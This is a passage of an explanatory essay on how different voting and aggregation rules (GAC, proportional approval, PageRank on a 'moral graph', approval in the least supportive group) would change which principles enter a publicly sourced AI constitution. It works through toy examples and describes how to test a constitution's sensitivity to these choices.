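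Clifford and colleagues studied principles that models had inferred from people's choices and didn't train models on them, but they argue that the same ambiguity affects constitutions used for training. In 2023, the random draws worked somewhat like a count of votes, because each principle had an equal chance of deciding a comparison. A developer who instead gave a model all 75 principles at once would be closer to using the other method, and might get a different model from the same text.

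This difference matters more now that Anthropic's constitution, like OpenAI's Model Spec, is a long document instead of a list of standalone principles. A long document can explain which considerations take priority and why, which would address the conflicts that the 2023 list left open. But the drafters would have to write much more of it themselves. They can put a popular sentence into a template with few changes, but to write pages of explanation they would have to supply reasons and priorities that nobody had voted on.

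*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that communities develop an AI constitution through repeated revision, so that the text can change as the society does. The idea comes from a debate in constitutional law over whether a constitution should keep its original meaning or evolve. Participants who disliked the refusal of a ghost story could ask for a change to the principle behind it. But somebody would still have to decide which proposed changes to make, and *Living constitutions* identifies who has that authority as one of the questions any such process has to answer.

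## Other rules for choosing principles

Anthropic and CIP used a procedure that rewards statements with support in every group, and they could have changed the groups, the cutoff or the merging without changing that. Other projects began from a different idea of what a good set of principles should do. The same votes can produce completely different sets of principles under these different approaches.

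### Five principles and two places

Suppose 100 people vote on five possible principles and the convener will choose two. Sixty of them belong to group A and 40 to group B.

| Principle | Approvals in A | Approvals in B | Total | GAC, without smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Q | 59 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| R | 33 | 22 | 55 | 0.3025 |
| T | 30 | 24 | 54 | 0.3000 |
| S | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

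R and T have mostly the same supporters. Everyone in A who approves T also approves R, and everyone in B who approves R also approves T.

If the convener takes the two principles with the most approvals, P and Q win. If the convener uses GAC, R and T win, because only they have any support in both groups. If the convener sets no limit on length and admits every principle that a majority approves, P, Q, R and T all win.

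Proportional approval voting (PAV) scores whole sets of principles instead of single ones. Each voter adds 1 point to a set for the first principle in it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. P and S together score 100, because every voter approves exactly one of them. The next-highest pairs, P with T and Q with S, each score 99. P and Q score 89.5, since 59 people approve both and add 1.5 points each, one person approves only P and adds 1, and group B adds nothing. R and T score 83.

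| Rule | Principles chosen | People who approve none of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most approvals | P, Q | 40 |
| GAC | R, T | 43 |
| PAV | P, S | 0 |
| Majority approval, no limit | P, Q, R, T | 16 |

Choosing the most-approved principles maximizes the total number of approvals, which is 119 in this case. That is a sensible aim if the same people don't lose every time, but here group B gets nothing.

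GAC is for finding common ground, but it scores each principle separately, so it doesn't account for R and T pleasing the same people. It therefore leaves slightly more people without any principle they like than choosing the majority's favourites does. A majority cutoff is for conveners who care how much support each principle has, regardless of how long the list becomes.

PAV is designed to give each part of the public a share of the list. Suppose there were 75 places, as many as the principles in the 2023 constitution, and A and B each approved a long list of statements that the other group didn't. PAV would give 45 places to A and 30 to B. Ranking by approvals would give all 75 to A. Under GAC, every statement would score zero, so there would be no basis for choosing among them.

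A proportional list is riskier for a constitution than for a committee, whose members can argue with one another. Nobody in B approves P and nobody in A approves S. If P is about concise answers and S is about accessibility, each group may not mind the other's principle. But if P requires the AI to stay out of political arguments and S requires it to take part, the model will be trained toward contradictory behavior. Approvals alone don't show whether a group is indifferent to a principle or opposed to it. Polis does record disagreement, so a convener could first remove any statement that many members of either group oppose and then apply PAV to the rest.

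PAV also needs to know which people approve both statements in a pair. In 2023, only about 19 of the 1,002 participants would have voted on both statements in any given pair if the software had shown statements evenly, so the convener would have had to estimate most of the overlaps. Small errors can also change the result. If two members of B had not approved S, PAV would have chosen P and T.

### Support in every demographic group

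Collective Dialogues, one of the ten teams in OpenAI's grant programme, looked for common ground as Anthropic and CIP did, but used different groups and a different score. The team defined demographic groups by characteristics such as age, gender, religion, race and political party, and scored each response by its approval in the group that liked it least (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*).

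This removes the clustering algorithm and the uncertainty about how many groups there are, but the convener still has to choose the categories. Adding a category, such as region or income, can lower a response's score but never raise it, so a convener who checks more categories will find less consensus.

The team ran the process three times with Americans, to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each run had the same steps:

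1. Between 250 and 300 people learned about the issue on Remesh, an online discussion platform, answered open questions and voted on one another's answers.
2. GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring answers into 30 to 40 draft clauses. The software ranked each clause by the score of the answer behind it, multiplied by an estimate of how well that answer justified the clause.
3. The organisers picked 7 to 15 clauses.
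4. Experts revised them.
5. Another 250 to 300 people commented, and the organisers revised the text again.
6. A new sample of 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the whole.

A run took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000. In the final votes, 75% supported the medical guidelines, 81% those on conflicts and 78% those on vaccines. Support in the least supportive demographic groups was 70%, 75% and 72%, respectively. Even on vaccines, 72% of Republicans, 76% of independents and 87% of Democrats were in favour.

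The final vote is an advantage over the 2023 exercise, which had none. But it provides little evidence about the scoring rule, because the organisers' choices after the scoring also shaped the text. They discarded at least half of the draft clauses to find a set that was well supported, diverse and coherent. One clause, which ranks medical sources by trustworthiness, came from a doctor's suggestion rather than from the public. It got 64% support, the second lowest in the medical guidelines. Konya and colleagues list the organisers' influence among the limitations of their process. They also didn't put a rival text to the vote, so nobody knows whether guidelines based on overall approval would have done worse.

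In every run, more people supported the guidelines after judging each clause than before. The scores are partly predictions, because participants could vote on only a fraction of the answers. The platform used a language model and a statistical model to estimate how each person would have voted on the rest. GAC uses only actual votes for its approval rates.

In an appendix, Konya and colleagues propose a formula that covers several rules at once. Let aⱼ be a statement's approval in group j, sⱼ that group's share of the population, and b the statement's lowest approval in any group. The score is a weighted average of the approval rates, in which group j has the weight

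e^(α(b − aⱼ)) × sⱼ^β

The convener chooses α and β. With α = 0 and β = 1, the score is overall approval. As α becomes very large, the least supportive group gets all the weight, which is the rule the team used. With α = 0 and β = 1/2, each group's weight is proportional to the square root of its size, so a small group has more influence than it would if groups were weighted by size, but still less than a large group.

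Among the five principles, ranking by overall approval selects P and Q, while ranking by approval in the least supportive group selects R and T. The square-root version selects P (0.5505) and R (0.5500), just ahead of T (0.545) and Q (0.541). A convener can therefore get three different pairs from the same votes by adjusting two numbers. Konya and colleagues consider the right setting an open question and say it may depend on the situation.

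### A proportional set of statements

To represent disagreement among participants, *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) summarises their opinions in a short list of statements, each meant to express the whole viewpoint of an equal share of the participants.

With 100 participants and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. A language model reads what participants wrote and drafts a statement that a group of 20 would all rate highly. The procedure sets those 20 aside and repeats the step with the remaining participants until it has five statements. The model can write statements that no participant proposed, and these may attract more agreement than anything participants submitted.

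Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies balanced justified representation, which ensures that a large enough and united enough group can't go completely unrepresented. Suppose n participants are assigned to k statements as evenly as possible. The condition holds if there is no group of at least n/k people who would all give some other statement a certain rating or better, but who all rate their assigned statements below that level.

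This condition protects only groups of at least n/k people. In the five-principle example n/k is 50, so the 40 members of B have no claim, and every possible pair of principles satisfies the condition. If the convener chose three principles instead of two, 34 people would be enough, and B would have a claim. PAV picks P and S even when choosing only two principles, so the two approaches to proportionality can produce different lists.

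The proof also assumes that the language model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. Fish and colleagues tested the predictions on ratings they had withheld from the model. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In August 2024 the team tried the method on abortion policy. It collected the views of 100 Americans, generated five statements and had another 100 Americans rate them. Three statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship. The researchers then matched each statement with 20 of the new participants to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 had said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

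The same participants also rated five statements that GPT-4o had written after reading all the responses, with no procedure to ensure proportionality. For this list, the figure was 78. The proportional method did better by only six people in 100, so most of the satisfaction seems to come from having five different statements to match people with. The participants' average rating across all ten statements was 2.74 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 5.31 for the matched statements on the proportional list.

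A list like this describes public opinion well, but it would make a poor constitution, because a single model can't follow a pro-choice and a pro-life statement at once. Fish and colleagues considered letting each statement cover one aspect of a viewpoint, which would be closer to a list of principles, but decided against it because they expected it to produce vague, inoffensive statements. The method might be more useful to a developer who wanted to offer several versions of a model, each trained on one viewpoint. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) continues the work with a system called PROSE, short for Proportional Slate Engine.

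### Values that people judge wiser

Vagueness is also the Democratic Fine-Tuning team's main complaint about the 2023 exercise. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that searching for agreement across groups tends to bring vague statements to the top, such as the principle favouring the response with "the most good qualities". The criticism is plausible, since a sentence that nobody can object to will do well in every group. But it would also do well under overall approval, so GAC isn't the only cause. Another of their examples, about rectifying historical injustices, is specific and divisive, and it closely resembles a seed statement that failed in 2023.

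Klingefjord and colleagues object to counting approvals at all. They argue that a rule that picks popular or widely shared values ignores what some people have learned from experience. They therefore asked participants which values were *wiser*. They define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, for instance because the wiser value makes clear what really mattered.

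The team recruited 500 people, representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when responding to it, and summarised their answers on a "values card" that they could edit. Participants who began with a slogan usually ended with something more personal.

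Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

They used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values, especially from high-scoring ones. Suppose that ten people judge A wiser than B, and six judge D wiser than A. A has more direct votes, but D comes first under PageRank because the credit A receives from B passes on to D. A vote for A therefore counts as indirect support for any value that people consider wiser than A.

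Klingefjord and colleagues compared PageRank with direct voting on their own data. They identified 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. These participants most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

This comparison isolates the effect of the rule, because both rankings use the same participants and judgements. However, it follows one value on one topic, so it's weak evidence that PageRank generally favours people with relevant experience. GPT-4 may also have influenced the judgements, because it was instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants.

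Participants liked the process. When the researchers showed them where their own value had ended up, next to one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. The team also ran two Polis conversations with similar samples, one of which repeated the 2023 exercise, and the team's own process scored higher than Polis on every relevant survey question. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule for choosing principles, because talking to an attentive interviewer for 15 minutes feels very different from voting on strangers' sentences, however the answers are then combined.

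### Strength of feeling

An approval counts the same whether the person cares deeply or hardly at all. The Inclusive.AI team compared several voting methods, including one in which participants distributed tokens across statements. In its 2024 review of the grant programme, OpenAI reports that people considered a method more democratic and fair if it showed how strongly voters felt and gave everyone an equal say.

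Tokens can also help a minority. Suppose that each of the 100 people in the five-principle example has ten tokens. If all 40 members of B put theirs on S, it gets 400. Group A has 600 tokens, which is too few to put two principles above 400, so S is certain to win one of the two places. But B's members would have to know to concentrate their tokens and coordinate to do so. If they spread their tokens over many statements, they could lose this guarantee even if they cared about S just as much.

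Like Collective Dialogues, Energize.AI's Aligned project and Recursive Public were designed to find proposals with strong support across polarised groups. Some participants in Recursive Public were interested in using AI to improve democratic processes but wary of giving it, or its developers, too much influence over those processes.

OpenAI didn't recommend one rule over the others. It described a tension between reaching consensus and representing diverse opinions. It concluded that speaking for a group means giving a platform to different viewpoints as well as siding with the majority.

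In one of its examples, a few people in every Collective Dialogues session felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions. They were outnumbered, so majority voting produced results they strongly disagreed with. The team's own scoring rule would have helped them only if they were concentrated in one demographic group. A proportional rule would have helped only if they were numerous enough to earn their view a place, and tokens only if they had enough to compete. Apart from a veto, none of these rules would do much for a very small group with very strong opinions.

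### Aims instead of policies

Some members of the Collective Dialogues team later applied the same selection rule to a different question. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) point out that people who disagree about what an AI should do may want the same outcome and disagree only about how to reach it. For example, two people might both want a user in a crisis to survive but expect different responses to help. The researchers therefore asked the public only about objectives and left the rules of behaviour to experts.

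They tested this approach on three kinds of mental health conversation, with about 600 Americans and seven mental health experts. About half of the Americans contributed views, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from them. The experts revised the drafts, and the other half of the Americans voted on them. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group.

Support for the finished sets of objectives was between 96% and 98%, and at least 92% in every demographic group. An earlier mental health policy from the original Collective Dialogues process had received 76%. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya and colleagues suspect that support was higher because people agree more easily on objectives than on policies.

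That is probably most of the explanation, because both processes scored the public's statements by their support in the least supportive group. The cutoff may also have contributed. The three Collective Dialogues policies of 2023 included clauses with as little as 63% support, which the new thresholds would have excluded.

The public supported the objectives almost unanimously, but the experts were much less united about the rules that determine how the model behaves. They wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation and judged whether each would help or hurt each objective. The researchers subtracted the share who expected harm from the share who expected a benefit. On this scale, from −1 to 1, the rules averaged 0.35, so the experts on the whole expected them to help. The process moved the more contentious decisions to seven experts, who may well have been better qualified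 to make them.

### Amending an existing document

In OpenAI's collective alignment project, reported in August 2025, participants compared responses rather than writing principles or voting on them. OpenAI used their choices to look for places where its Model Spec might need to change. When it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that February, OpenAI was already running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

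About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the US. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people could reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI also had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

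The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI cautions that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and would have appeared even with a different Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a researcher read the participants' choices and reasons and suggested changes. In the other, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI tried two versions of the automated method, one that read conversations in large batches and one that read them one at a time. Their proposals overlapped substantially, which is some evidence that the results didn't depend on this choice. But only the researcher noticed that participants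 would want the AI to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority. The existing text therefore changed only if participants disagreed with it and the company accepted the change. In the five-principle example, by contrast, the votes alone determine the list.

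This approach lets reviewers consider risks that don't appear in any single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation. Participants also judge actual behaviour, so nobody has to guess what a sentence like "AI should not be scary" would mean in practice. However, OpenAI chose the prompts, and it didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. The method also works only for a developer that already has a document it is willing to defend.

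OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared, and it acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone. It suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective. OpenAI's later *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the ways of gathering public feedback that the company is investing in.

### How much of the difference comes from the rule

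The headline figures from these projects look comparable, but each measures something different.

| Project | How it chose | Participants | Headline result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collective Dialogues (Konya and colleagues) | Approval in the least supportive demographic group, followed by selection and editing | 1,500 or 1,600 Americans per run | 75–81% supported the guidelines |
| Generative Social Choice (Fish and colleagues) | Proportional list of five statements | 200 Americans, in two samples | 84% felt that their matched statement captured their view very well |
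| Democratic Fine-Tuning (Klingefjord and colleagues) | PageRank on judgements of wisdom | 500 Americans | 89% thought their value's position was fair |
| Chain of Alignment (Konya and colleagues) | Minimum support overall and in every demographic group | About 600 Americans | 96–98% supported the objectives |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI) | Company review of disagreements with an existing text | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | About 80% agreement with a model's reading of the text |

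A person could think their value was placed fairly in the moral graph and still oppose a model trained on the winning values. Someone who feels well represented by one of five statements may strongly dislike the other four. So the table can't show that one rule satisfies people better than another.

The participants differ less across projects than the questions do, since four of the five projects recruited Americans online. However, they may all share a bias. OpenAI's grant teams found that people recruited online were often more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism went with greater support for AI's behaviour in general. Many of the teams also found that opinions changed frequently, even from day to day, so two projects could get different answers from the same population under the same rule.

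To measure the effect of the rule, researchers have to apply several rules to the same preferences. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related problem. Each person has numerical weights for how much different features of an option matter to them. A collective set of weights then repeatedly ranks new options, as a scoring system for donated kidneys might.

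Under one proposed rule, each group should influence the collective ranking in proportion to its size. If 40% of people share a view, the collective ranking should agree with theirs on at least 40% of the pairs of options, on average. The usual method, averaging everyone's weights, can fall far short of this.

The alternative from Baharav and colleagues treats each set of weights as a direction in space. If options are spread evenly in all directions, two sets of weights d degrees apart agree on a fraction 1 − d/180 of pairs. Suppose groups of 60% and 40% have weights 170 degrees apart, so they disagree about almost everything. The ordinary average lies about 19 degrees from the majority and 151 from the minority, so it matches the majority's preference on 90% of pairs and the minority's on 16%. Baharav and colleagues instead choose the direction that minimises the average squared angle to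 everyone's weights. That direction lies 68 degrees from the majority and 102 from the minority, so it matches their preferences on 62% and 43% of pairs. They prove that this "angular mean" always gives each group at least its share over the long run, as long as the options are spread evenly.

They then compared five rules on preferences from three earlier studies, about self-driving cars, kidney allocation and food donations. All five rules performed almost identically, because most people's weights pointed in similar directions. When the researchers kept only the two features that produced the most varied disagreement in each dataset, the rules' performance differed sharply. In the kidney data, the ordinary average gave the worst-off participant only 0.3 times their entitled share. The angular mean gave 3.3 times the entitled share, and a rule that can adjust its weights as it builds each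 ranking gave 76 times.

These multiples represent little actual agreement, because each of the 404 participants in the kidney data was entitled to agreement on only about 0.25% of pairs. A person who got 3.3 times that much would still disagree with the collective ranking on 99% of pairs. The researchers deliberately constructed the divided datasets, so the results don't show how often such divisions occur.

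The pattern probably carries over to constitutions, although Baharav and colleagues combined weights rather than written principles. If 95% of each opinion group approves a statement about honesty, it will rank high whether the rule uses overall approval, GAC or approval in the least supportive group. The rules give different results for statements like P and S, which one group wants and the other doesn't. Since most statements in 2023 drew wide agreement, many of the 75 principles would probably have been chosen under a different rule too. The choice of rule would have mattered most for contested statements, such as those on the common good and individual liberty.

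## How to test a constitution for sensitivity

Anyone who has the votes can check which principles would survive a change of procedure. A full test has eight steps:

1. Publish the anonymised votes, the statements and the code.
2. List the defensible options for each choice before calculating any results.
3. Build a constitution from every combination of those options.
4. Resample the participants and repeat the calculation.
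5. Count how many of the constitutions contain each principle.
6. Measure how much the constitutions have in common.
7. Separate the stable principles, which survive every procedure tested, from those that depend on a choice.
8. Put the finished text back to participants.

Researchers in psychology and statistics call the second and third steps a multiverse analysis. They run one dataset through every defensible combination of choices and report the range of results. Some draw a specification curve, a chart that sorts the results by size and marks the choices behind each one. They mostly use these methods when the result is a single number, such as the size of an effect. A constitution is a list of principles, so its convener has to count how often each principle survives and measure how much the lists overlap.

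### Preparing the votes and the options

Anyone who reanalyses the 2023 votes should begin by rebuilding the original constitution with the original settings. If that fails, later differences could come from mistakes in the code rather than from the aggregation choices being tested.

Gelauff describes some traps in Polis data. The database stores an agreement as −1 and a disagreement as +1, but the exported files reverse the signs. An analyst who confused the two conventions would build a constitution from the least popular statements. The exports also keep the votes on statements that moderators later rejected, although Polis ignores those votes when it forms opinion groups. An export doesn't contain enough information to reproduce the reported groups, so the analyst has to calculate new ones and treat the reported groups as one option among several.

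For the 2023 votes, the list of options might look like this:

| Choice | Used in 2023 | Other options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | The 1,002 judged valid | Everyone with at least seven votes |
| Opinion groups | Two | One, three or four |
| Score | GAC | Overall approval; approval in the least supportive group |
| Cutoff | 95 ideas | 58 principles; the top half of the statements |
| Merging | Three editors, by consensus | A second team of editors; no merging |
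| Rewording | By hand | By a language model |

These options make 432 combinations. A computer can handle the first four choices, which account for 72 of them, but people have to do the merging. They can save most of the work by grouping all 275 statements by idea once and using the same groups for every list.

Individually reasonable options can combine into an unreasonable procedure. For instance, if the convener kept the 2023 threshold of 0.723 but used five groups instead of two, a statement that every group liked equally would need about 94% approval instead of 85%. The convener should leave out such combinations and explain why.

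The convener should publish the list of options before seeing any results. Otherwise it could quietly drop an option that removes a principle it favours. It should also invite critics to add options, since people who have designed a procedure may struggle to think of reasonable alternatives.

### A small example

Suppose 400 people vote on four statements, and everyone votes on all of them. They belong to four blocks of 100, with these approval rates:

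| Statement | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be honest | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Stay neutral on politics | 99% | 55% | 92% | 92% | 84.5% |
| Protect privacy | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Keep answers short | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |

The convener considers three ways of grouping these people. With two groups, blocks 1 and 2 form one group and blocks 3 and 4 the other. With three groups, blocks 1 and 2 are separate and blocks 3 and 4 stay together. With four, each block is its own group. The convener also considers three scores (overall approval, GAC without smoothing, and approval in the least supportive group) and three cutoffs (one, two or three places). Combining these choices gives 27 constitutions.

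Honesty comes first under every score and every grouping, so it appears in all 27. Neutrality appears in 11:

| Score | Groups | Neutrality | Privacy | Neutrality's rank | Constitutions with neutrality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall approval | Two, three or four | 0.845 | 0.830 | 2 | 6 of 9 |
| GAC | Two | 0.708 | 0.689 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| GAC | Three | 0.501 | 0.572 | 3 | 1 of 3 |
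| GAC | Four | 0.461 | 0.475 | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Least supportive group | Two | 0.770 | 0.830 | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Least supportive group | Three or four | 0.550 | 0.830 | 4 | 0 of 6 |

Privacy appears in 14 constitutions and short answers in only 2.

The convener should test combinations of changes as well as changing one choice at a time. Suppose the original procedure used GAC as the score, two groups and a cutoff of two places. The principle on short answers gets in only if all three change at once, so a convener who changed only one or two would not find out that it could be included.

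### What a survival count shows

The choices tested don't affect honesty's place, but they do affect neutrality's. The table shows that neutrality does well when the convener averages block 2 with other people and badly when block 2 counts separately. The decision is therefore whether the reluctance of 45 people in block 2 should keep out a principle that most of the others want. Participants could discuss that question much more easily than how many clusters to use.

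Neutrality survives in 11 of the 27 constitutions, or 41%, but that percentage depends on which options the convener tested, even with identical votes, so it isn't the probability that neutrality is a correct choice. Overall approval ignores the groups, so the nine constitutions that use it are three constitutions, each counted three times. If the convener counts each of the three once, neutrality survives in 7 of 21, or 33%. If the convener had left approval in the least supportive group out of the original 27, the count would have been 10 of 18, or 56%. Leaving out overall approval instead would have given 5 of 18, or 28%.

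A perfect count has the same limitation. Testing more options can make a stable principle unstable but never the reverse, so a convener who tests very few options will report a more stable constitution. The shortest list tested also limits how many principles can be stable. In the example, the shortest list has one statement, so at most one principle could appear in all 27 constitutions. Reporting the counts separately for each length is more informative. Neutrality appears in none of the nine constitutions with one statement, four of the nine with two and seven of the nine with three.

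A principle that survives every recalculation could still depend on the steps before the vote. If moderators blocked a better statement about honesty, no analysis of the votes on the remaining statements can recover it.

### Separating choices from chance

A different sample of participants would have voted differently, so some principles would change even if the procedure stayed the same. Analysts usually estimate this variation with the bootstrap. For the 2023 data, the analyst would draw 1,002 participants at random from the original 1,002, allowing repeats, then form new opinion groups, score the statements and build the constitution again. The analyst would repeat all of this perhaps 1,000 times for each procedure.

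Resampling should draw whole participants with all their votes, because one person's votes are related. Gelauff applied the same principle to a collection of Polis conversations, resampling whole conversations because the participants in each one share the same statements and convener. Gelauff also recalculated results at different thresholds. For instance, the share of statements with more agreement than disagreement varied only from 80.2% to 83.6% as the minimum number of votes rose from one to fifty.

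In the small example, neutrality leads privacy by 1.5 percentage points on overall approval. With 400 voters, the standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points, so privacy would lead in roughly 28% of new samples. Neutrality's count of 11 would therefore vary from sample to sample. Honesty's lead of 10.5 points would almost never disappear.

The convener should report instability from sampling separately from instability caused by the choice of procedure, because they need different remedies. If a principle survives in only 60% of resamples under every procedure, the convener needs more votes. If it survives in nearly all resamples under one score and hardly any under another, more votes won't help, and someone has to choose a score and defend the choice.

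### Comparing whole constitutions

The simplest measure of overlap between two lists is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of statements that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. In the small example, one procedure selects honesty and neutrality and another selects honesty and privacy. The two lists share one statement out of three, so the index is 0.33.

An alternative is the Hamming distance, the share of all candidate statements that two procedures treat differently. Suppose two procedures each admit 112 of the 275 statements from 2023 and have 100 in common. The Jaccard index is 100/124, or 0.81, and the Hamming distance is 24/275, or 9%. Two lists of 112 drawn at random would share about 46 statements, for a Jaccard index of 0.26 and a Hamming distance of 48%. The lists would still match on 52% of the statements because the Hamming distance counts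 shared omissions as agreement, and each list leaves out more than half of the statements.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet faced a similar choice in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) when they measured how alike two opinions were, based on who had approved each one. They preferred the Hamming distance because a missing approval in their data meant disapproval, so shared disapproval was as informative as shared approval. For constitutions, the Jaccard index is usually better, because knowing that two procedures both rejected a statement hardly anybody liked isn't very informative.

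The Jaccard index can also make a difference in length look like a disagreement. If all 58 principles in one list appear in a list of 75, the index is only 0.77. The convener should therefore also report the share of the shorter list that appears in the longer one, which is 100% here.

These comparisons work best on the original statements, because two teams of editors could word the same statements differently when turning them into principles. The public's constitution and Anthropic's own shared roughly half of their concepts, which provides a useful benchmark. If two defensible procedures applied to the same votes produced lists that overlapped no more than that, the choice of procedure would matter about as much as the choice between asking the public and asking the company's employees.

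### What researchers have tested so far

Huang and colleagues recommended sensitivity analyses of their method and suggested checking whether different methods of gathering public input lead to similar results. They did neither in their paper, so it contains no survival counts for the 75 principles. Gelauff's August 2026 overview of earlier research on Polis doesn't describe a reanalysis of the 2023 votes either. But Gelauff was interested in studies of many conversations, so a reanalysis could easily exist without appearing there.

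Other data provide better evidence of how much the choice of rule matters. Hafid and colleagues applied several rules to the same votes from American discussions about the right to protest. The discussions took place on Remesh, the platform that the Collective Dialogues team used. The researchers selected small sets of opinions from six questions, each with 105 to 307 participants. On four of the questions, even five opinions chosen at random left fewer than 5% of participants without one they approved. On the other two, which the researchers classed as controversial, the figure was over 20%.

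On the controversial questions, choosing the most-approved opinions represented people no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Scoring each opinion by its approval in the political group that liked it least worked better, but usually not as well as rules designed for proportional representation. Those rules had the largest advantage when they selected only two or three opinions. No rule was best on every measure, which included consensus, variety and avoiding repetition. On the four questions with broad agreement, every rule represented people better.

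Hafid and colleagues also tested their choice to count a missing vote as approval whenever Remesh's estimate for it was above 50%. They repeated the analysis on data from a virtual UK citizens' assembly, where every vote was real, and the main findings held. But their study measures how well each set of opinions represents people, not how often a particular opinion survives. Its sets also contain only a few opinions, so they leave out far more than a constitution with dozens of principles does.

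In an MIT master's thesis, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) ran a randomised controlled trial of three ways to reduce an online discussion to a small set of comments. Venkat asked a nationally representative sample how well the results represented them. The first method was Polis's own, based on its opinion groups. The second drew on social choice theory and aimed to include all perspectives. The third drew on argumentation theory and aimed to avoid contradictions between comments within each perspective.

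Participants consistently felt that the social choice method represented their concerns better than Polis's did. Randomisation makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between separate projects. However, Venkat's abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the difference, so readers can't tell from it whether the improvement was large enough to matter. Venkat also says the social choice method needs more theoretical work before anyone can fully adapt it to real use.

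The argumentation approach could help with contradictions between principles, but it adds another choice to test, which is how to identify conflicts. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) describes one such method, which combines people's approvals with a record of which arguments conflict. A moderator can supply that record, participants can build it together, or software can extract it from the text. Each source could identify different conflicts, so the same votes could produce a different set of statements.

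### Choosing the most consistent rule

A convener who finds that the rules disagree still has to choose one. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose letting the votes decide. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, works as follows:

1. Divide the voters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each candidate rule to both groups separately.
3. Measure how much the two results differ.
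4. Choose the rule with the smallest difference, averaged over many random divisions.

Berker and colleagues compare two rankings by counting the pairs of items ranked in opposite orders. Suppose one half of the voters produces the order honesty, neutrality, privacy, short answers, and the other half produces honesty, privacy, short answers, neutrality. The two halves disagree on two of the six pairs. A tie in either ranking counts as half a disagreement, because otherwise a rule that declared everything tied would look perfectly consistent.

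The idea has precedents. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two panels review some of the same papers. The panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers, which critics took as a sign that the process was arbitrary. Researchers also choose the number of clusters in a dataset by favouring a number that gives similar results on different samples. A convener could use the same check on Polis's opinion groups as well as on the scoring rule.

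Berker and colleagues don't assume that a correct ranking exists, so their method suits questions of value. When they tested it on artificial data that did have a correct ranking, it chose the rule most likely to recover that ranking. They also argue that a formal method for choosing rules makes it harder for a powerful participant to change the rules for its own benefit. But the convener still chooses the candidate rules and the measure of disagreement, so part of the discretion moves to those choices.

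The more serious problem is that a consistent rule can be unfair. A rule that always returned the same ranking, whatever the votes, would be perfectly consistent. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by considering only those that treat all voters alike and all items alike, but the remaining rules can still consistently give a minority no influence. Suppose 600 people want one principle and 400 want another, and there is room for one. If 500 of these 1,000 people were drawn at random, about 300 would favour the majority's principle, with a standard deviation of about 8. Ranking by overall approval would therefore choose that principle practically every time and score almost perfectly for consistency, however strongly the 400 objected.

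Judging rules by their consistency may favour those that protect minorities less. A score that depends heavily on the smaller group will tend to vary more between random halves of the participants, because fewer people are in that group. For a borderline statement in 2023, the standard error of the approval rate was about 5 percentage points in the smaller group, compared with 3 for all participants.

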